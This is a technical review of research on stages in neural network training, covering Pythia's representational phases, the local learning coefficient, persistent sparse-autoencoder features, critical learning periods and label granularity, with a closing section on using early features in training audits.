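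The phases also lined up with changes in the models' behaviour. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest earlier match for the current text and predicts whatever followed it most often. The agreement peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorising short phrases to using longer contexts, but acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational. Rank and accuracy both have long trends over training, and any two quantities with such trends will correlate across checkpoints.

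One experiment in the same paper makes it harder to attribute the gain in accuracy to compression. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's representations left accuracy on multiple-choice science questions at about 84 per cent, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 23 per cent. The drop in effective rank may only reflect growth in the largest directions, which the task doesn't seem to need.

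Li and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they tested in a linear model with a few classes. The model first separated the common classes, then expanded its representations, and finally fitted in the rare classes by reusing directions that were already strong, which lowered the effective rank. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had about as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. Language models have very unequal token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the explanation could apply to them. Training a small transformer on artificial text with equally frequent tokens would be a good test.

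### Whether the boundaries coincide

The first boundary in each of these two studies probably marks the same event. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), Pythia's learning rate peaks at step 1,430. The public checkpoints on either side are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so researchers can't use them to distinguish the end of warm-up from the start of feature formation.

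Ge and colleagues describe only two phases, with no counterpart to the second boundary. The two studies also measure different word statistics, which may explain why they seem to disagree about when the model learns them. Ge and colleagues tested single tokens and pairs, while the matches in the other study were usually at least four tokens long. Together, the results suggest that Pythia learns short patterns before longer ones.

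Results from other measures of Pythia differ. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found an early compression, then an expansion, then a late compression in Pythia-410M. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a measure of Pythia-1.4B that likewise fell, recovered and fell again. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) places the main changes in Pythia-12B much later.

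| Study | Measure | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Strength of crosscoder features | Around step 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank | End of warm-up, and again at a later peak |
| *Information Structure in Mappings* | Entropy of the representations | Twice early, once late |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Share of final concepts that are active | By steps 5,000, 20,000 and 40,000 |

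The late dates come partly from the method. Sawmya and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the finished model and applied it to earlier checkpoints, so a concept could count as missing from a checkpoint just because its direction later rotated. They also used no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 5,000, so their first jump could have happened anywhere in that interval. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. This looks more like an unstable measurement than a real loss and recovery of knowledge.

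The agreement around step 1,000 is better evidence for a stage, but the training schedule might explain it. The learning rate rises during warm-up, making each update larger, which could speed up many changes at once. The learning rate can affect when features appear, as it did in He and colleagues' small models. Training the same model with several lengths of warm-up would show whether the boundary moves with the schedule or occurs after the same amount of training text.

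Comparing models with different batch sizes could also help show whether a boundary between stages depends on the number of training steps or the amount of text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia, which sees about 2 million tokens per step, with models that see half a million. If a boundary depends on the amount of text, it should come after about four times as many steps in the models with smaller batches. However, the study examines the models' predictions, and the same comparison is needed for their representations.

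### The local learning coefficient

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to find stages without deciding beforehand which features or abilities to look for. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a given solution. Near a minimum w* with loss L(w*), the volume of the region where the loss is below L(w*) + ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

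| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume left when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 71% |
| w⁴, which is flatter | 1/4 | 84% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | 1/2 | 71% |

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that λ is d/2 in an ordinary statistical model with d parameters. Neural networks usually have lower values because many combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss, a property called degeneracy. A lower λ means a more degenerate and, in this sense, simpler solution.

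Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

where n is the number of examples, β controls how strongly the procedure favours low losses, and E is an average over randomly sampled weights near w*. The sampler makes noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps it close to w*. For the loss w², with nβ = 100 and a very weak penalty, the sampled weights have an average loss of 0.005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.005 = 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 0.0025 and the estimate is 1/4. Both agree with the table.

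The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With n examples, the solution that a Bayesian learner prefers approximately minimises

nL + λ log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.07 and a λ of 7, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 8.5. With 100 examples, the totals are 39.2 and 44.1, so the simple solution is preferred. With 1,000 examples, they are 118.4 and 108.7, so the complex one is preferred. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and the number of examples isn't the number of training steps, so the argument is an analogy for how a network might move between solutions during training.

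### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They placed stage boundaries at plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing, and then looked for other changes within each stage.

| Steps | What else changed |
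|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came to match the frequencies of word pairs |
| 900–6,500 | The model learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, while λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |

The first boundary meets the definition of a transition well. The model's outputs matched word-pair frequencies most closely at almost the same step as the plateau, which was measured by perturbing the model's weights. Other boundaries are less distinct, because the attention heads that later formed the copying circuit were already becoming connected in the second interval, and the previous-token heads kept developing in the fourth.

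Similar divisions appeared with other random seeds, so the plateaus are probably not just noise. But Hoogland and colleagues tracked many quantities, and some of them would probably change near any boundary. One control would be to draw random boundaries and count how many changes fall near them. They also looked for plateaus on a logarithmic time axis. An exact peak or trough occurs at the same training step on a linear or logarithmic axis, but a slowing of growth can look like a plateau on only one of them.

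Falling values of λ are a problem for simple theories of development. In deep linear networks, training adds one distinction after another, so the solution should become more complex and λ should rise. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer to infer linear rules from examples, and λ also fell for long periods of training. Many weights in the transformer's last normalisation step went to zero during these periods, which may account for part of the fall, but they do not offer a full explanation.

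### What a change in the coefficient leaves out

A change in λ shows that the loss surface around the network has changed, but it doesn't show what the network has learned. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of λ for networks that store up to six features in two dimensions. When the network goes from storing five features to storing six, λ rises from 7 to 8.5, because three more weights become fixed and each adds 1/2. But a variant of the five-feature solution, with a higher loss, also has a λ of 8.5, so λ alone can't distinguish it from the six-feature solution.

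Hoogland and colleagues accept that researchers still have to interpret a change after detecting it. But they argue that λ also has an advantage, because researchers can use it before they understand the mechanism, which they can't do with the measures used for grokking.

Another reply is to make the measure more specific. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* varies only the weights of one attention head, or calculates the loss on one kind of text. A standard clustering algorithm, given only each head's curve over training, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Two induction heads had nearly the same final value on ordinary text, but one had a higher value on code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Removing it did more harm where the repeated patterns contained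 punctuation and special characters, which supported the prediction.

This is a good guide to where to look, but the ablation was still necessary to find out what the head did. The estimates are also limited because the theory assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the values. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applies the same coefficient to transformers that sort lists, but most of this work is still on very small models.

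### Many small jumps

A smooth loss curve could also be the sum of many abrupt changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, in order of how often the skills are useful. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−α), the loss that remains after n skills is

L ∝ Σ k^(−α) ≈ n^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

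where the sum runs over the skills not yet learned. With α = 2, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. After the first hundred, the next skill removes only about 1 per cent of what remains, so its arrival would be invisible in the total.

The loss curve alone doesn't show how skills are learned. If the time to learn each skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, halving the remaining loss takes four times as many steps when α = 2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a Domino model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, so halving the loss takes only twice as many steps for the same α. The paper notes that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. Many gradual changes can also add up to a smooth curve, so evidence for small jumps has to come from breaking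 the loss down.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) uses a method called POLCA to find sudden improvements that don't show up in the total loss. POLCA splits the change in each example's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in weight space, and groups examples whose parts change in similar ways. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Several groups improved suddenly along one direction although their total loss fell smoothly. Grouping examples by total loss revealed sudden improvements only very early in training.

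A sudden change along one direction isn't necessarily a sudden gain in ability. If a group's loss falls by 0.8 along one direction and rises by 0.6 along another, the model has improved by only 0.2 on those examples. Some groups moved in opposite directions, such as noun phrases that rename the preceding noun and similar-looking items in lists. The method may therefore have found when the model began to treat two constructions differently, which would be a change in representation even if the total loss barely moved.

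A stage would require many small jumps to happen close together. If a network learns skills one at a time in order of frequency, training has thousands of transitions but no period with its own kind of change. One test would be to compare the number of Ge and colleagues' features that form in each interval with the steady rate a frequency-based model predicts. An excess near step 1,000 would be good evidence for a stage if it still appeared after the same amount of text when the warm-up changed.

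## Whether early structure shapes what forms later

Many of Pythia's features form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. It is tempting to conclude that the rest of the network develops around them, but an early date can't show that by itself. Three claims need separate evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some structure forms early and lasts | Track features across checkpoints |
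| The finished network depends on that structure | Remove it after training and measure the damage |
| Later structure depends on it | Change it during training and see what forms instead |

A network can need an early structure in order to form later ones but not need it once training is over, much as a house needs scaffolding only while it is being built. The trained network can also depend on a structure that played no part in forming any other.

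Stecher and colleagues make versions of all three claims about Pythia. They call the early, lasting features the "carrier scaffold", a name that suggests later structure depends on them, but they acknowledge their evidence is correlational.

### Counting events in a feature's life

The study covers Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, with dictionaries for four layers of each model. After matching features by their firing patterns, the researchers turned Stecher's processes into events they could count. The rules depend on how many other features a feature contains, meaning how many have firing sets that lie mostly inside its own. In simplified form, the rules and the counts for Pythia-160M are:

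| Event | Rule | Steps 0–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | No match at the earlier checkpoint | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Decay | No match at the later checkpoint | 225 | 77 | 366 |
| Task-general | Contains more features than before, and now at least 10 | 723 | 51 | 224 |
| Abstraction | Contains more than before, and now 1 to 9 | 277 | 12 | 41 |
| Differentiation | Contains fewer than before, and now none | 339 | 154 | 268 |

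The counts are in thousands of firings, so a new feature that fires on 1,000 of the sampled tokens adds 1,000 to the total. (The late decay count includes the failure of the layer-11 dictionary.)

These rules don't always match the processes they are named after. Suppose a dog feature contains no others. The network then forms five narrower features, for puppies, terriers and so on, that fire only where the dog feature does. The dog feature now contains five others, so the study records an abstraction, even though the dog feature hasn't changed. The network has only added finer distinctions, which is closer to differentiation.

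Stecher and colleagues also report that the number of births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1 per cent of training. Dividing by the number of steps can exaggerate such a fall, because two dictionaries trained separately on the same network already differ, and these differences can be counted as births. If they produced 100 false births in every comparison, the rate would be 0.1 births per step over an interval of 1,000 steps and 0.0025 over 40,000 steps. That is a 40-fold fall even though the network behaved the same throughout.

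The fall is at least partly real, since the total firings of new features also dropped sharply after the first interval. But none of the seven checkpoints lies between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't show how the birth rate changed within that period or support the paper's further claim that births came before abstractions during it.

### What persistence guarantees

Stecher and colleagues call a feature persistent if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, 37 of which were already present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 29 of which were present by then. At step 1,000, Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

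The definition guarantees part of this result. A feature born after step 40,000 can be present at no more than three of the six checkpoints, so it can't qualify. The researchers tested other thresholds and found that stricter ones raised the share of early births:

| Checkpoints required | Persistent features | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| At least 5 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
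| All 6 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

The paper takes this as evidence that the early dates don't depend on the choice of threshold, but the same 37 features appear in every row. The stricter thresholds removed only features that formed later, which had fewer checkpoints at which to qualify, and a feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at step 1,000. A fairer test would follow features that formed at different times for the same number of steps and compare how many survive.

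Appearing early is also a poor predictor of whether a feature will persist. Of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000, only 37 (about 1 in 86) became persistent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's 43 per cent survival rate for the quarter of these features with the most varied firing patterns. That would be about 340 features, all of which should meet the persistence rule as stated.

An appendix mentions further criteria that may explain the gap, including that persistent features contain many others and that their decoder directions steadily sharpen. If the researchers used these criteria to select features, the finding that the directions of persistent features settle gradually is also partly a result of the selection.

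### What the finished network depends on

To measure how much the finished models depend on the persistent features, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from all four layers. They compared the rise in loss with that from removing two control groups of about the same size. The first group contained broad features that had been stable at fewer checkpoints, and the second contained features that contain no others, matched to the persistent ones by layer and firing rate. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95 per cent intervals.

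| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Containing no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, the persistent features clearly matter most, and repetitions with other random seeds gave the same gap between them and the less persistent ones. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for those two groups overlap substantially. If the two groups are treated as independent, the difference of 0.33 nats has an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.82, so it could be zero. The researchers used the same 32 stretches of text for each group, so analyzing the difference on each stretch might give a clearer answer.

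The paper also describes the persistent features in Pythia-160M as 91 times as important as features that contain no others. This figure comes from dividing by 0.01, an effect that can't be distinguished from zero. If the true effect were 0.05, the ratio would be 18. In the larger model, the ratio is about 2, and features that contain no others matter more than the less persistent broad ones.

Persistence may not have caused the differences either. The less persistent group had the same number of features in each layer, but these may have fired less often or more weakly. Removing features that contribute more to the activations should do more damage, regardless of how long they have persisted. A better control would match the groups by the total size of their contributions.

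The biggest problem is that removing the less interpretable of the 51 features in Pythia-160M raises the loss far more than removing the others. An automatic labelling procedure gave 32 of the features a meaning, such as a word ending or a sentence opener, with high or medium confidence. The other 19 mostly respond to things like undecodable characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and separators from web pages. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, compared with 0.001 for the 32.

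Excluding the 19 features leaves almost no effect, which is evidence against Stecher and colleagues' claim that their result survives without them. The 32 interpretable features also don't seem to matter as backups for the other 19. If they did, removing all 51 should do more damage than the two separate removals combined, and it did not.

The interval for the 19 features is also very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55 nats, which suggests that a few stretches of text account for most of the damage. It would help to know whether those stretches are garbled text or ordinary English. If they are ordinary English, the features may matter because they shift the activations by an amount that later layers have adapted to, rather than because of what they respond to.

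### Firing patterns and directions

The firing patterns of the persistent features settle well before their decoder directions do. Stecher and colleagues argue that a feature's importance comes from belonging to the persistent group, rather than from its individual direction. But restoring the step-1,000 directions in the fully trained Pythia-160M did slightly more damage than removing the features. The same was true in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.61 nats.

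The features lost more of their value than would be expected if a settled firing pattern were most of what mattered. Restoring the early encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, did less damage (0.58 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.44 in Pythia-410M). A rotation of the layers could explain both results, but a feature's firing pattern at step 1,000 clearly isn't enough to predict its effect on the finished model's output.

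### Predicting which features will last

The researchers also tried to predict which features would become persistent, using firing patterns at step 1,000. They fitted a logistic regression to six measures of each feature, including how varied its firing was and how many other features it contained. The AUC was 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the predictor scores a random feature that becomes persistent above a random one that does not 80 per cent of the time.

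This sounds better than it is, because persistent features are so rare:

| Top-scoring features examined | Persistent ones found (of 37) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

Examining the top 37 features is about nine times as productive as choosing at random, but it still misses 33 of the 37. Examining 370 features would find 17 of them, just under half. The predictor can't find any of the 14 persistent features that weren't present at step 1,000.

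Some of the measure's success may also come from how the researchers chose the features. If a feature had to contain many others to count as persistent, then the number it contained at step 1,000 would help predict persistence almost by definition. Broad features may also be easier to match across checkpoints, because their correlations are calculated from more tokens.

### Links that grow during training

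Stecher and colleagues argue that the persistent features shape later development. As evidence, they count how many other features they can reach from the persistent ones by following containment links. Between step 1,000 and the end of training, the share of active features inside this hierarchy rose from 31 to 64 per cent in Pythia-160M and from 23 to 53 per cent in Pythia-410M.

In Pythia-160M, much of the rise in the hierarchy's share of active features comes from a fall in the total number of active features. The hierarchy grew from 987 features to 1,535, while that total fell from 3,198 to 2,408. Had the total stayed the same, the final share would have been 48 per cent instead of 64. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share rose from 45 to 62 per cent, although the hierarchy gained only 19 features. Over the same interval, the layer-11 dictionary lost nearly all its active features.

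A chain of links can also connect features that never fire on the same token. Suppose feature B fires on 1,000 tokens and feature A fires on 900 of them, so there is a link from A to B. Feature C fires on 100 tokens, and B fires on 90 of them, so there is a link from B to C. Those 90 tokens could all be among the 100 that A misses. C then counts as a descendant of A, even though the two may never fire together.

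Even if a narrow feature fires only on inputs where a broad feature also fires, the narrow feature could have formed in the same way without the broad one.

### Interfering with broad categories

The same group's 2026 preprint on vision, *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, reports that features useful for the whole task dominate first, followed by groupings into superclasses and then distinctions between classes. This order held across 55 training runs, three families of architecture and two datasets. Corrupting the boundaries between superclasses during training impaired the later distinctions between classes. A curriculum that built the broad categories first reduced what the preprint calls differentiation cost 6.7-fold and halved overfitting, while nearly preserving accuracy.

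This is the right kind of experiment, but corrupting superclasses can harm a network for other reasons. Labelling some dogs as lorries blurs the boundary between animals and vehicles, but it also gives the network wrong information about dogs. A control would corrupt the same number of labels within superclasses, for example by labelling some dogs as cats. If labelling dogs as lorries does more lasting damage, the broad boundary probably matters in its own right.

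The curriculum result is weaker evidence that fine distinctions depend on broad ones. The networks reached about the same accuracy without learning the broad categories first. The later phase may also have needed less training only because the network did some of the learning earlier, so the comparison should include the training used to build the broad categories.

### Suppressing syntax in a language model

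Testing for assembly requires suppressing an earlier component during training, and an experiment on language models comes closer to doing this. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Some attention heads in these models come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern appeared abruptly early in training, along with a steep drop in loss, and grammatical abilities followed.

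Chen and colleagues manipulated the pattern during training and found that the models needed it to develop grammatical abilities. But suppressing it briefly improved the resulting models. Their explanation is that the pattern can crowd out other useful ways of processing text.

If researchers suppress a component throughout training, it is also missing from the finished model, so a loss of grammatical ability might show only that the finished model uses it. Brief suppression allows the component to form afterwards, so researchers can test whether it needs to form at the usual time. The improvement after brief suppression suggests that the models needed these attention patterns at some point, but didn't need them to form at the usual time.

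### Damage that lasts

In animals, a critical period is a time early in life when abnormal experience has permanent effects. For example, kittens that grow up with one eye covered can permanently lose vision in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for similar periods in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs.

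If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, during the period of rapid learning, and little or none when it began much later.

The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, though over a longer period, so the falling learning rate can't fully explain it. That rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch and was only 5 per cent of its starting value after 100 epochs, so a network that first saw sharp images at that point could make only small changes. The pattern also appeared with Adam, in a residual network, and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits.

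The effect depended on what the network learned early in training. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, apparently because a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail is useless, while one trained on noise learns little about images. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels had no lasting effect.

Corrupting superclass boundaries early in training may do lasting damage, even though permuting labels does not. If every dog carries the label "ship" and every ship the label "dog", the network still has to separate dogs from ships, and it can correct the names later by changing its last layer. If the labels instead grouped half the dogs with half the ships, the network would need different features.

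Achille and colleagues also used Fisher information to measure how strongly small changes to the network's weights affect its output. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. In networks that trained on blurred images for 100 epochs, the output came to depend more on the upper layers, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the blur ended. These results are good evidence that early training can constrain later development, but they don't identify which early features the later ones needed.

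### Early advantage without building blocks

Deep linear networks show that early events can have lasting effects even if no feature is built from another. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add together. Let a and b be the strengths with which pathways A and B transmit a mode of strength s. If each pathway has two layers that start out equally strong, then

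τ da/dt = 2a(s − a − b) and τ db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Both pathways grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them stays constant as long as both are learning. Suppose s = 1 and both start at 0.001. Pausing pathway B at different times gives these results:

| When B stops learning | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From the start until A reaches 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
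| From when both are at 0.3 until A reaches 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| After both reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pausing pathway B early in training leaves it permanently behind pathway A, because two-layer pathways then grow by the same proportion, which widens the gap between them. With one layer each, they would grow by the same amount, and A would end at 0.55 and B at 0.45. With more than two layers, the pathway that is ahead grows by a larger proportion, so its relative lead also increases.

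When the data contain several modes, a pause in the middle of training affects only the modes the network hasn't yet learned. Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. The combined output was the same in every case, so the pause changed only where the network represented the features.

The early features matter here because A and B compete to learn the same modes. Once A has learned a mode, no error remains for B to learn it from. When Kleinman and colleagues also prevented A from learning one particular mode, B learned exactly that mode. An early feature can therefore determine where later learning happens without becoming part of the later features.

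In another experiment, early training did affect performance. Networks were trained on 2,000 entries of a 100 by 100 table and had to fill in the rest. The full table had rank 5, meaning five modes were enough to produce it. Long pretraining on a table of rank 10 made a three-layer network worse at this task, but pretraining on one of rank 2 did not. A one-layer network was unaffected.

The amount of data explains a lot of this. A rank-10 table of this size has 1,900 degrees of freedom, nearly enough to fit 2,000 entries regardless of their values, so the network could keep modes left over from pretraining and still fit the data. With 4,000 entries it couldn't, and the harm disappeared. Early structure is therefore more likely to limit later learning when it fits the new data well enough that little error remains to correct it.

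### Traces of a first language

Early structure can last and be useful in speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad. When a model switched from German to French, its ability to recognise German fell almost to the level of guessing without hearing the audio. Its French was as good as that of a model trained only on French, with 93.6 and 93.7 per cent accuracy in predicting the next piece of text.

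Traces of German remained in the first 4 of the encoder's 12 layers. Across the experiments, models relearned their first language 14 per cent faster than models that had never encountered it. They also relearned it faster than models that had started with a related language, so general experience with similar sounds can't explain all of the advantage.

Plantinga and colleagues then replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the first language, and the advantage shrank substantially or disappeared. This ties the effect to the earliest layers, whereas most studies of critical periods don't tie their effects to particular layers. Early training shaped later learning by making the old language easier to recover, and it didn't make the new one worse.

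Other speech models don't show critical periods. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on recordings of speech to children, without transcripts. Humans usually find a second language harder to learn if they start it later, but models that started later tended to be better at telling the second language's sounds apart.

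### Coarse and fine labels

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* that training on broad categories first can do harm, even though it might seem a good way to develop fine distinctions. They pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of photographs, and varied only how finely the labels divided the photographs. They then trained the model further on the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet.

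| Classes in pretraining | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |
| No pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 77.9% |

A network first pretrained on 38 broad classes did worse than one without that pretraining, although it had seen about ten times as many images. Hong and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified network and artificial data. To tell cats from dogs, the network can rely on features that most cats or most dogs share. Once these features bring the loss close to zero, there is too little error left for it to learn much about the rarer features of each breed. A network trained on breed labels has to learn both the shared features and the rarer ones.

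This result is consistent with the finding that networks learn broad distinctions first. Malashin and colleagues found that order in classifiers trained only on fine labels, so such networks don't need separate training on broad categories. The pretraining result is evidence against the idea that training on broad categories alone provides a good foundation. A short period of training on broad labels might still help where full pretraining hurts. Varying the length of that period in the same network would test this.

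Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on different sets of labels and tested them on 11 broad categories of living things. Moderately fine biological labels gave the best results, very fine labels were less useful, and random labels did worst.

Networks trained on coarse labels still keep some fine distinctions. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), a network trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 separated some classes within a superclass if they looked different enough. When the superclasses were random mixtures of classes, the network separated the classes within them much better, presumably because it had to recognise each class to assign it to the right superclass.

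### What early prediction would need for an audit

Stecher and colleagues suggest that researchers could use firing patterns at step 1,000 to decide which features deserve attention, long before a model is finished. In an audit, this could help catch an unwanted ability while the training is still easy to change. Their predictor isn't close to being usable for this, partly because it predicts whether a feature will persist, which doesn't show whether the feature is dangerous. The persistent features that mattered most in Pythia-160M mainly respond to things like undecodable characters.

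A useful predictor would have to forecast something auditors care about, such as which features will affect a particular behaviour, and work on models it wasn't fitted to. Stecher and colleagues' predictor had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 on layers left out of the fitting, but those layers belonged to the same model. A harder test would fit the predictor on one training run and apply it, without adjustment, to another with different data or a different size. The test should also compare the predictor with simple rules, because in Pythia-160M a single measure, how varied a feature's firing was, provided most of the predictor's accuracy.

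Auditors would also need to know when during training to look. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work placed critical periods early in training but gave no systematic way to find when they end in a particular run. It proposes a method for finding this, mainly to save computation by dropping compute-heavy training techniques once they stop helping. An audit at a single early checkpoint would miss features that form later. In Pythia-410M, 20 of the 49 persistent features weren't yet present at step 1,000.

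Before acting on a warning, researchers need evidence that early changes last. If they remove a flagged feature at step 1,000 and the network rebuilds it by step 10,000, the warning was of little use. They could test this by removing flagged features from one copy of a model and equally active unflagged features from another, then training both copies on the same data in the same order. If later development depends on the flagged features, the two copies should end up different in ways that those features would explain.
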